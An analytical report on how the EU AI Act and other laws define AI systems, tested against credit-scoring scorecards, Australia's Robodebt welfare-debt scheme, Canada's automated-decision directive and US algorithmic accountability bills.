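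This reading is probably better, since it respects the Act's wording and excludes little that could hurt people. But the Commission weakens it by suggesting that years of established use could indicate that a system does only basic data processing. That makes little sense if the exclusion depends on what the system does. ICCL objects that a system's age should be irrelevant. Spam filters support this objection, since statistical ones have been widely used since the early 2000s and the Commission still counts them as AI. A test of age would also make the law depend on the AI effect, because systems would stop counting as AI as people got used to them.

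During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression should count as AI, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). The paper reports that practitioners and regulators were still uncertain in 2026, despite the guidelines.

### The European Law Institute's alternative

Two months before the guidelines appeared, the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation of lawyers, proposed a different test to the Commission. *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024) names the law professor Christiane Wendehorst and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler as the drafters. They had already set out the idea in a 2024 article on resolving what its title calls "legal and technical inconsistencies" in the Act's concept of an AI system (title given in University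 of Vienna's *Shaping AI Regulation*, 2025).

The test looks at three factors, which ELI's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) lists:

1. the amount of data or specialist knowledge that went into developing the system
2. the extent to which the system creates know-how while it operates
3. the "degree of formal indeterminacy" of its outputs, which roughly means how far they lack a single answer that one can prove correct

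Groß illustrates the third factor by comparing a tax calculator with an automated credit rating. The calculated tax is either right or wrong, but weighing someone's income against their payment history leaves room for discretion. He describes the second factor a little differently from the ELI, as whether a system optimises its behaviour in use, and gives the example of a navigation system that reroutes drivers around traffic jams.

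Under this approach, a program that ranks job applicants scores high on the first factor if it learned from thousands of past hirings. It may score zero on the second, but it scores high on the third because no formula can prove who deserves the job. By contrast, the minimax chess program contains some expert knowledge and works out its moves during the game, but the rules of chess determine exactly who has won.

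The third factor has an advantage over the Commission's tests because it relates to a reason for regulating. A rejected applicant can't check a ranking and prove it wrong, as a taxpayer can with a calculation. The approach also openly treats the difference between AI and other software as a matter of degree.

But a court still has to decide whether a system is AI, so somebody must set how much of each factor is enough and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Without such rules, two courts could agree about every feature of the applicant-ranking program and still classify it differently. Borderline products were already a concern at the ELI's webinar, where Wendehorst and Nessler discussed spelling and grammar checkers that the Commission's guidelines might misclassify as AI.

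### What depends on the answer

The Act's bans apply only to AI systems. One ban covers social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in ways that are unjustified or unrelated to what they did. A town that calculated the ratings with a model trained on residents' records could break this ban. But if officials wrote a simple table of points for good and bad behaviour, the software that added them up would probably not be an AI system, and the ban would not apply. Residents might still have remedies under other laws, such as data protection law.

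Companies that break one of the Act's bans risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk or transparency duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For smaller firms, the limit is usually the lower of the two figures.

The dates changed in 2026, when the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's final vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The table gives the dates now in force under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

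| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The definition, the original bans and the duty on AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
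| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and access to public benefits | 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027 |

The extra time for marking AI-generated content does not apply to the other transparency duties, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

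The Omnibus did not change Article 3(1). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change in the text and shows none there. Legislators instead narrowed the category of "safety component", which can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. They clarified that software used solely for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer can apply that test by asking what the software is for and what happens if it fails, without deciding whether it infers.

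Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission issued draft guidelines in 2026 on which AI systems are high-risk. They interpret Article 6, which applies only to programs that meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The Court of Justice may still have to interpret that definition in the Bulgarian case about accident-simulation software.

Older systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties even if they are clearly AI. Under the amended Act, the duties do not apply to a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. A firm that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

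Companies that provide or professionally use any system that meets the definition, even a spam filter, must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The Commission overlooks this duty when it writes in its guidelines that the "vast majority" of AI systems are subject to no requirements under the Act. The Omnibus softened the duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

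The law firm Linklaters doubts that the definition's vagueness matters much. Its *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* argues that the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, and that the question is "largely academic" elsewhere, since little depends on the definition for most software. This is convincing for face recognition or chatbots, which run on large neural networks, but much less so for decisions about benefits, jobs or loans, where a regression model with a dozen inputs can be enough and the guidelines are least clear.

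## A credit scorecard tested against the AI Act

Banks and credit bureaus score people to predict whether they will repay a loan. The AI Act lists this as a high-risk use, because a low score can keep someone from getting a mortgage, a flat or a phone contract. But many scores come from logistic regression, which paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines may place outside the definition of an AI system. If so, the Act regulates credit scoring in principle but leaves out many of the models that lenders use. Nine months after the guidelines first appeared, banking supervisors still saw "no clarity yet" on the question (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025, *AI's impact on banking*).

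A lot depends on the answer. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk scoring system must:

- manage the risks to applicants for as long as the system is in use
- train and test it on relevant, representative data, and look for bias in them
- document how it works and make it keep logs
- design it so that people can oversee it
- make it accurate, robust and secure
- check that it meets these requirements, and register it in an EU database

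Before a bank first uses such a system, it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. It must also monitor the system, tell applicants about it and, if a refused applicant asks, explain the system's role in the decision. A bank that builds its own scorecard has the provider's duties as well.

### Five levels of inference

In their June 2026 paper *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Maximilian Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven of the Fraunhofer research institute for intelligent analysis in Germany look for a principled way to classify such models. They start from the idea in Recital 12 that an AI system derives models from data, and ask how much of the path from input to output the data have shaped.

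| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people wrote the whole path | A rule that refuses anyone below a set income | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made options the system uses | A program that picks the inputs for a regression from a list | Unclear |
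| 3a | The structure itself, in a form one can write out | A decision tree, which works out its own series of yes-or-no questions | Yes |
| 3b | The structure itself, but with no rules to write out | A program that judges applicants by the past borrowers most like them | Yes |
| 4 | Even the concepts the system works with | A deep neural network, such as a large language model | Yes |

The framework covers only systems that learn from data. It leaves out expert systems, which can also count as AI, so the "no" at level 0 is reliable only for plain rules.

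The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also less sharp than the table suggests. Suppose a program can divide a scale from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers. With one cut, it has 99 options, and choosing among them is level 2. With ten cuts, it has nearly 16 trillion, and it makes little sense to say that people supplied the list.

### Two scorecards from the same loans

A credit scorecard is a table that gives an applicant points for facts such as income or late payments, and the lender adds up the points. Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards to predict which borrowers would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. They used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, with 70% of the records for building the scorecards and the rest for testing them. Just under 7% of the borrowers used to build them had fallen that far behind. They left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons.

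The first step is binning, which divides a fact such as income into ranges and treats everyone in a range alike. Each range, or bin, gets a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of reliable borrowers who fall into the bin and the share of defaulters who do. For example, people who had paid 30 to 59 days late at least twice were almost seven times as common among defaulters as among reliable borrowers, so that bin has a strongly negative weight of evidence (−1.895).

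Logistic regression then combines these values into a probability of default:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the applicant's weight of evidence for one fact, each w sets how much that fact counts, and b is a constant. A computer chooses the w's and b so that the formula fits the past loans as well as possible. The fraction turns z into a chance of default between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 50%, and a z of −3 gives about 5%. Poretschkin and Naeven then converted the result into whole points, scaled so that 20 extra points double the odds of repayment.

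The two scorecards differ in whether people or programs chose the bins and the facts before the computer fitted the weights. For the automated one, a decision tree set the edges of the bins. Another program added facts one at a time and stopped when the next would hardly improve the predictions. People only set limits, such as a minimum of 5% of borrowers in each bin. For the manual one, Poretschkin and Naeven set the edges of the bins after studying tables of default rates, and selected the facts by a measure of how well each predicted default.

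Some of the resulting points are as follows:

| Applicant's record | Automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Never 30–59 days late in the past two years | 8 | 8 |
| 30–59 days late once | −13 | −14 |
| 30–59 days late twice or more | −28 | −29 |
| At least 90 days late, once or more | −36 | −35 |
| Monthly income of 4,500 | −3 | −2 |
| Uses 55% of available credit | −12 | 0 |

On the manual scorecard, someone with two such late payments scores 37 points lower than someone with none, which cuts the odds of repayment by a factor of about 3.6.

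The usual measure of a scorecard's accuracy is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who paid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The automated scorecard reached 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502, so out of 10,000 such pairs the automated one would rank about 15 more correctly. It had a slightly larger lead in average precision (0.3737 against 0.3602), a measure that suits data with few defaulters.

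Overall accuracy can hide differences in how the two scorecards rate the same applicant. Each scorecard uses six facts, but they have only five in common. An applicant who uses 55% of their available credit loses 12 points on one scorecard and none on the other (last row of the table). Other things being equal, the 12-point difference changes the predicted odds of repayment by a factor of about 1.5.

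### How the method of construction changes the law

Poretschkin and Naeven classify a system by the highest level found anywhere in its construction. The decision tree puts the automated scorecard at level 3a, although the final formula is an ordinary logistic regression. This makes the automated scorecard a high-risk AI system, while the manual scorecard, at level 1, may not be an AI system.

Applicants could not tell which of the two scorecards had rejected them. An inspector who saw an income bin ending at 3,920.50 might infer that a program chose the limit, but a bank can round such numbers, so the inspector would need the bank's records of how it developed the scorecard.

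A bank can also change the classification late in the process. In the automated scorecard, two neighbouring income bins carry the same points, and an expert would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven think such edits leave the scorecard at level 3a. But discarding the program's bins and setting new ones "destroys the capability to infer". A bank could therefore run the program, look at its bins, draw similar ones and select the facts by hand, and end up at level 1. In this experiment the manual method's AUROC was 0.0015 lower, a small loss in exchange for avoiding the high-risk duties.

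The word "manual" is also generous, because Poretschkin and Naeven moved the edges of their bins back and forth to predict default better, which is roughly what the decision tree did. They count this step as level 0 because people did the reasoning. Recital 12 of the Act gives this some support, since it refers to a capability *of AI systems* to derive models. But it makes no difference to the applicant whether a person or a program found that people with low incomes default more often.

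The experiment used one dataset with ten facts about each borrower, while lenders often start with hundreds. Poretschkin and Naeven argue that this doesn't affect their analysis. They are right about the levels, but it might affect the comparison of accuracy. With hundreds of facts, a program could find combinations that a person would miss, and the manual method might then cost a bank more.

### Two readings of level 1

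Whether the manual scorecard is an AI system depends on what counts as deriving a model from data. On one reading, people supply the model when they choose the formula and its inputs, and the data only determine its numbers. Paragraph 42 supports this reading if it excludes regression in general. Level 1 then falls outside the Act, and level 2 is in doubt.

On the other reading, fitting a logistic formula's weights is already inference, because the formula predicts nothing without them and they come from the data. ICCL reads the Act this way. The drafting history gives this reading some support, because the version that the EU's governments agreed in 2022 named logistic regression in a recital as an example of machine learning. The final Act dropped the example. That could mean that legislators changed their minds, but they were also removing lists of techniques in general.

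The second reading fits the Act better, since Recital 12 sets no minimum for how much of a model must come from data. Poretschkin and Naeven also point out that speeding up optimisation, the subject of paragraph 42, generally has nothing to do with how people use regression models, but they don't choose between the two readings.

### What lenders want

Lenders favour the first reading, and they lobbied for it before the Act was final. The *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), issued by the European Banking Federation (EBF) with other finance groups, describes credit scores as mostly based on "traditional and straightforward statistical techniques", including logistic regression and decision trees. ACCIS, the association of European credit bureaus, also signed it, according to the EBF's *Understanding Credit Scoring*. Including decision trees weakens the lenders' case, because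 a decision tree is on level 3a and its structure is learned from data.

*Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that departments of the Commission also disagreed about logistic regression in credit scoring, and that this delayed the guidelines. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's lobby group, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower definition. A late compromise might explain why paragraph 42 is so hard to follow.

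Financial firms disagree about how clearly the guidelines exclude regression. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 banks and insurers, treats the exclusion as explicit but warns that the EU's AI Office may be reconsidering it. A position paper by the German actuaries' association DAV (2026) says the guidelines leave "considerable scope for interpretation".

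The German banks argue that regression is transparent, that people choose its structure, and that it does not adapt by itself. The last argument would exclude too much, since the Act does not require an AI system to adapt. Singh and colleagues report on workshops with 13 banks that use AI. For credit scoring, these banks mostly use decision-tree models. None of them lets a model keep learning once it is in use, so the argument would exclude their models too.

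The German Banking Industry Committee also proposes its own test, under which a regression counts as part of an AI system only if something else in the system shapes the "decision-shaping logic", for example by selecting the inputs in a way not fully determined by fixed rules. The automated scorecard might well count under this test, because a program chose its bins and inputs, though a bank could reply that the program followed fixed rules. The test also mentions methods that use data to alter the weighting of inputs, which, taken literally, includes fitting any regression.

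### The European Central Bank's exemption

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has asked for an exemption twice. In its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 29 December 2021* (2021), the ECB noted that the first draft of the Act would make an ordinary logistic-regression scorecard high-risk. It wanted to exempt stand-alone regression and decision trees, but only if they were under human supervision and had a minor impact on the assessment of a person's creditworthiness. Few scorecards would have met the last condition, since their purpose is usually to assess creditworthiness.

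In the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026), the ECB now asks for linear and logistic regression to be excluded from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring, unless they are part of a more complex AI system. The request no longer includes decision trees or the two conditions. The ECB doesn't explain whether a decision tree that only sets the bins makes a system "more complex", so the status of the automated scorecard would remain uncertain.

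AFME, a lobby group for banks in Europe's financial markets, cites the ECB's opinion to support its view that static logistic regression is not AI at all. But the ECB's main request would allow a regression to be an AI system and still exempt it from the high-risk duties. That is a more honest solution, because it doesn't require denying that a model fitted to data has learned from them.

The ECB argues that people can fully explain a regression, so it lacks the "black-box" character that the duties mainly address, and that bank supervisors already check such models. A bank that meets similar obligations under financial law also automatically satisfies some of the AI Act's requirements. But bank supervisors mainly ask whether a bank's models endanger the bank. The ECB says that it has no mandate to enforce the AI Act, and that supervisors like it generally will not or cannot pursue breaches.

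A transparent model can also be unfair. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The logistic regression did not use sensitive characteristics, yet a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group received favourable results at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. A neural network was more accurate but less fair, with a ratio of 0.58. One correction, giving some past cases more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 with little loss of accuracy.

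These results give the ECB some support, since the simpler model was less unfair. But they also show why it matters whether the duties apply, because bias has to be found before it can be corrected, and the Act requires looking for it only in high-risk systems. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, opposes the exemption for a similar reason, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. It argues that regression can seriously affect people's rights in credit, insurance and welfare.

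### The Commission's draft of 2026

The Commission could have settled the matter in its draft guidance on the high-risk category, which Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) dates to 19 May 2026. That guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), devotes several pages to credit scoring but does not mention logistic regression. Its introductory chapter refers readers back to the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which caused the confusion.

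The draft is clearer about the use itself. A credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A credit bureau's system is high-risk even if another company makes the lending decision. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt, as are those that assess only companies or decide only on non-essential products such as holiday loans.

The European Commission also says that a system stays in the high-risk category even if a human reviews its output. A bank must therefore still meet the high-risk duties if a loan officer confirms each score. Under South Korea's guidelines, real human review can take a system out of the equivalent category.

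The law firm DLA Piper (2026) welcomes the clarifications but doubts that they will solve many of the financial sector's problems. The Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Like the guidelines on the definition, the final version will not bind courts.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers credit scores whether or not they come from AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still ask for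 human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score and the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit bureaus had argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only calculate scores and the banks decide. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. The Court reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if Article 22 covered only the bank's decision, because the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give one.

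The Court did not need to classify SCHUFA's statistical method. Its reasoning applies equally to the automated scorecard and the manual one, and even to a table of points that a loan officer made up, as long as a computer adds them up. A judge has to find out what the lender does with the score, and the lender's files can help. A lender that almost never lends to people below a certain score draws strongly on the score.

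Article 22 also has a weakness, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), banks reported that AI usually supports a human decision on credit, although they often automate small retail loans. They disagreed about what counts as human involvement, and in some cases it meant explaining the decision to a customer who asked. A person who only explains a refusal has not decided anything, so Article 22 should still apply. It is less clear whether it applies when a loan officer reads each file but follows the score nearly every time.

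The GDPR also helps people mainly after a lender has turned them down. It requires an impact assessment for this kind of scoring, but has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules on training data. An applicant rejected by the manual scorecard may be able to demand that a person review the case. But if that scorecard is not an AI system, the AI Act does not require the bank to test its data for bias before putting the scorecard into use.

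## Robodebt: harm from an automated system that needed no AI

Unlike the manual scorecard, whose weights a computer had fitted to past loans, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic with no fitted weights. It compared two sets of income records and billed hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, often for money they did not owe. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, published its findings in July 2023.

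### The averaging error

Under Australian law, benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings every two weeks. Employers report to the tax office, and may give a single total for the year. The department had long compared the two records, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year its staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details.

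Robodebt replaced most of this work with a program. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the inquiry's overview, describes how it worked:

1. The program compared the employer's total with the earnings that the recipient had declared.
2. If they differed, a letter told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, the program divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
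4. Wherever this average made the benefit look too high, the program counted the difference as a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other half. The employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200.

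| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit paid | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | 200 | 200 |
| Supposed overpayment | 0 | 400 |

Over the 13 fortnights of unemployment, the supposed debt comes to 5,200 dollars, or 5,720 with the penalty. The person owes nothing, because they declared everything truthfully and received exactly what the law allowed.

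Averaging is sure to be right only for someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially unlikely to have such steady earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Recipients also had trouble correcting the figures. The program went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off them. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

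### What it cost and how it ended

In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. Its staff had previously reviewed about that many files in a year. *Accountability and justice*, which called for a Royal Commission, estimated that the department billed about 433,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

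Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. In November the government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income, and it settled the second case with a court declaration that such averages were not enough to establish a debt.

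The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme instead cost the government a net A$565 million. Compensation continues, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that about 125,000 people would pay no tax on their payouts.

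### Would an AI law have covered it?

Under the EU's inference test, Robodebt was almost certainly not an AI system. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of "a system of business rules" that stayed the same until people changed it. Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people.

In everyday English, the program did infer something. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes recipients as having to rebut "the inference" that they had under-reported their income. But officials had decided in advance to draw this conclusion from a mismatch, and the program applied their rule to everyone.

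The AI Act lists reclaiming public benefits as a high-risk use, so its high-risk duties would have applied if the department had trained a model on past cases to estimate fortnightly earnings. That model might well have been more accurate, since it could have learned that students earn more in the holidays. A welfare agency could therefore avoid the Act by choosing the cruder method, as Bryson feared.

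The result is less clear under a definition based on likeness to humans. South Korea's phrase "human intellectual abilities" could cover Robodebt if read literally, because dividing a year's pay by 26 takes some thought. A narrower reading would exclude it. The White House budget office's interpretation of the American definition excludes Robodebt because people wrote all of the system's rules. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said Robodebt was technically not AI.

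Likeness to humans was a poor guide to harm in Robodebt. The compliance officers could notice that someone had changed jobs, or ask an employer when the work had ended. The program did neither, which is largely why it got so many cases wrong. A program that worked more like an officer would have been less likely to make this mistake, even though it would have been more likely to count as AI.

Robodebt is a reason to think that intelligence is the wrong marker of harm. It hurt people because the department treated a rough calculation as proof of debt and left them to disprove it, in too many cases for staff to check. None of this required the program to be intelligent. Chaney (2026), an independent member of the Australian parliament, argues that most automated decision-making is much more basic than AI but that the same rules should apply to both.

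Intelligence is still relevant. Anyone who learned of the averaging could understand the error in minutes, whereas errors in a neural network are rarely so easy to understand. The Royal Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could make failures harder to trace and even more disastrous. This is a good reason to impose extra duties on systems that are hard to explain, but it doesn't justify exempting simple systems from all duties.

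### Canada's directive

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has had rules that apply whether or not a system is AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines AI as technology for tasks that would "ordinarily require biological brainpower", but its duties apply to an "automated decision system", which is "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The definition lists rules-based systems among the techniques such systems use.

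Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making should cover a system like Robodebt if a Canadian welfare department built one today. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems whose rules people developed using their own judgment. The department might argue that the program only does arithmetic, because the guide excludes systems that "automate calculations" or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. But no statute told Robodebt's officials to average people's income. They chose averaging as a substitute for evidence that compliance officers used to gather and weigh.

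The exclusion could still leave a serious gap. If Canadian law permitted averaging, a department running a scheme like Robodebt could argue that its program merely followed a legislated rule. The directive might then not apply, although people would receive the same bills as under Robodebt. Australia's Ombudsman uses a broader concept, and its guide includes systems that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*.

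The directive also does not apply to Canada's tax agency, which pays child benefits, so it would not cover a system like Robodebt run by that agency.

Where the directive applies, a department must first assess the system's impact on a scale from I to IV. Robodebt would probably belong at level III, which covers high impacts that can be hard to reverse. The table compares the main duties at that level in the 2023 text with what happened in Australia.

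| Canadian duty | What happened in Australia |
|---|---|
| Consult lawyers from the concept stage | Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. |
| Publish an impact assessment and an expert review before launch | The department launched the full online system without properly evaluating its trials. |
| Check that the data are relevant and accurate | The program used totals for up to a year to judge what people had earned in a fortnight. |
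| Tell people about the automation and explain the decision | The debt notices did not explain the calculation. |
| Have a person make the final decision | The department aimed to keep its staff out of most cases. |
| Tell people how they can challenge the decision | People could appeal, but the department's documents made it almost impossible to work out what had happened. |

The duty to have a person decide would have changed the scheme most. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme issued debts without meaningful human intervention. But a department could try to avoid this duty by claiming that refunds make the harm reversible. That might put the system at level II, where a program may decide alone.

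Publishing the assessment would probably have helped too, because welfare lawyers could have noticed the averaging before the first letters went out. The duty to consult lawyers would have helped less, since Australian officials already had legal advice and did not follow it.

The directive is also an internal government policy, not a statute. Officials who hid income averaging from their own cabinet might have written a misleading assessment. The 2023 text requires tests for bias but does not expressly require tests for accuracy. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding tests for accuracy and requiring departments to record complaints. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments strengthened testing and monitoring.

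### Robodebt was already illegal

Arguably, Australia needed no new definition of AI to stop Robodebt, because the scheme already broke the law. The Social Security Act required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told the responsible minister that the plan would need a change in legislation, but by early March the draft cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed. In 2018, a law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging income was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised.

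In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The commission cleared four other people of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings. If officials were willing to ignore social security law and mislead a watchdog, they might also have ignored an AI law. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina also blames human judgment rather than the machine.

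As the reply says, Australia did not need another law to make averaging illegal. But the scheme ran for four years in breach of the existing law, partly because few people could see what the program was doing. Several tribunal members did, and ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department corrected the individual cases but continued the scheme. If the department had been required to publish its method and explain every bill, people could have enforced the existing law much sooner.

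So Robodebt is an argument for better enforcement and new disclosure duties, but not for widening the definition of AI. Lawmakers can apply such duties directly to automated decisions, as Canada does and as Article 22 of the GDPR does in part. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with plain explanations, a clear path to review, and published rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

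In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney is more doubtful about what such reforms can achieve, arguing that they better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of these failures.

### What Australia has done since

Australia has not yet enacted the framework. In November 2023 the government promised only to consider an oversight body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies.

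Officials have tightened the rules for drafting new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) warns that Senate committees will check whether a bill lets a computer program make discretionary decisions, such as whether someone has "made reasonable efforts". This check would not have caught Robodebt, because the government never put income averaging into a bill.

Automation in welfare has continued without the framework. In June 2026 the Sydney university UTS criticised a disability insurance bill for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards (UTS, 2026). *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill in August amid government denials about automation. In October the employment department announced that it would resume some automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors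 and failures to apply social security policy, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). The department says it is making the necessary IT changes.

In September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill that would put most of the Royal Commission's ideas into law. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before automating significant decisions and explain the results to the people affected. Staff would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and the bill would generally forbid automating discretionary judgments. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them. The bill was still before parliament in late November.

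Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) cites a recent dispute over funding for older people's care. By this account, nobody could override an algorithm's decisions for most of a year, even when they were wrong, until pressure from the Senate led to a partial fix. If the rules prohibited overrides, officials were following the law, and stricter enforcement would not have helped the people who received too little care.

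## Tools defined by their part in a decision: New York City, California and Colorado

Canada's directive binds government departments, but American lawmakers have tried to regulate private companies in a similar way, by looking at what a tool does in a decision about a person, whatever technique it uses. Cavello and colleagues trace this approach to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill in the US Congress that would have required large companies to assess their riskier systems for problems such as bias and inaccuracy. Congress never passed it, but drafters still borrow from it.

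The bill defined an automated decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" and affects consumers. It named machine learning and statistics only as examples. Both of Poretschkin and Naeven's credit scorecards would count, as would a program like Robodebt if a company ran it, because the definition covers a system regardless of where its weights or rules came from. Eleanor Tursman points out in the handbook that such definitions needed no update after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the OECD revised its text.

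The weakness of this approach is its breadth. A pocket calculator facilitates human decision making when a landlord uses it to work out whether an applicant can afford the rent. A 2022 version of the bill narrowed the definition by requiring the result of the computation to serve as a basis for a decision or judgment, and by excluding "passive computing infrastructure" such as web hosting and data storage. The landlord's calculator might still qualify because the decision is based on its result.

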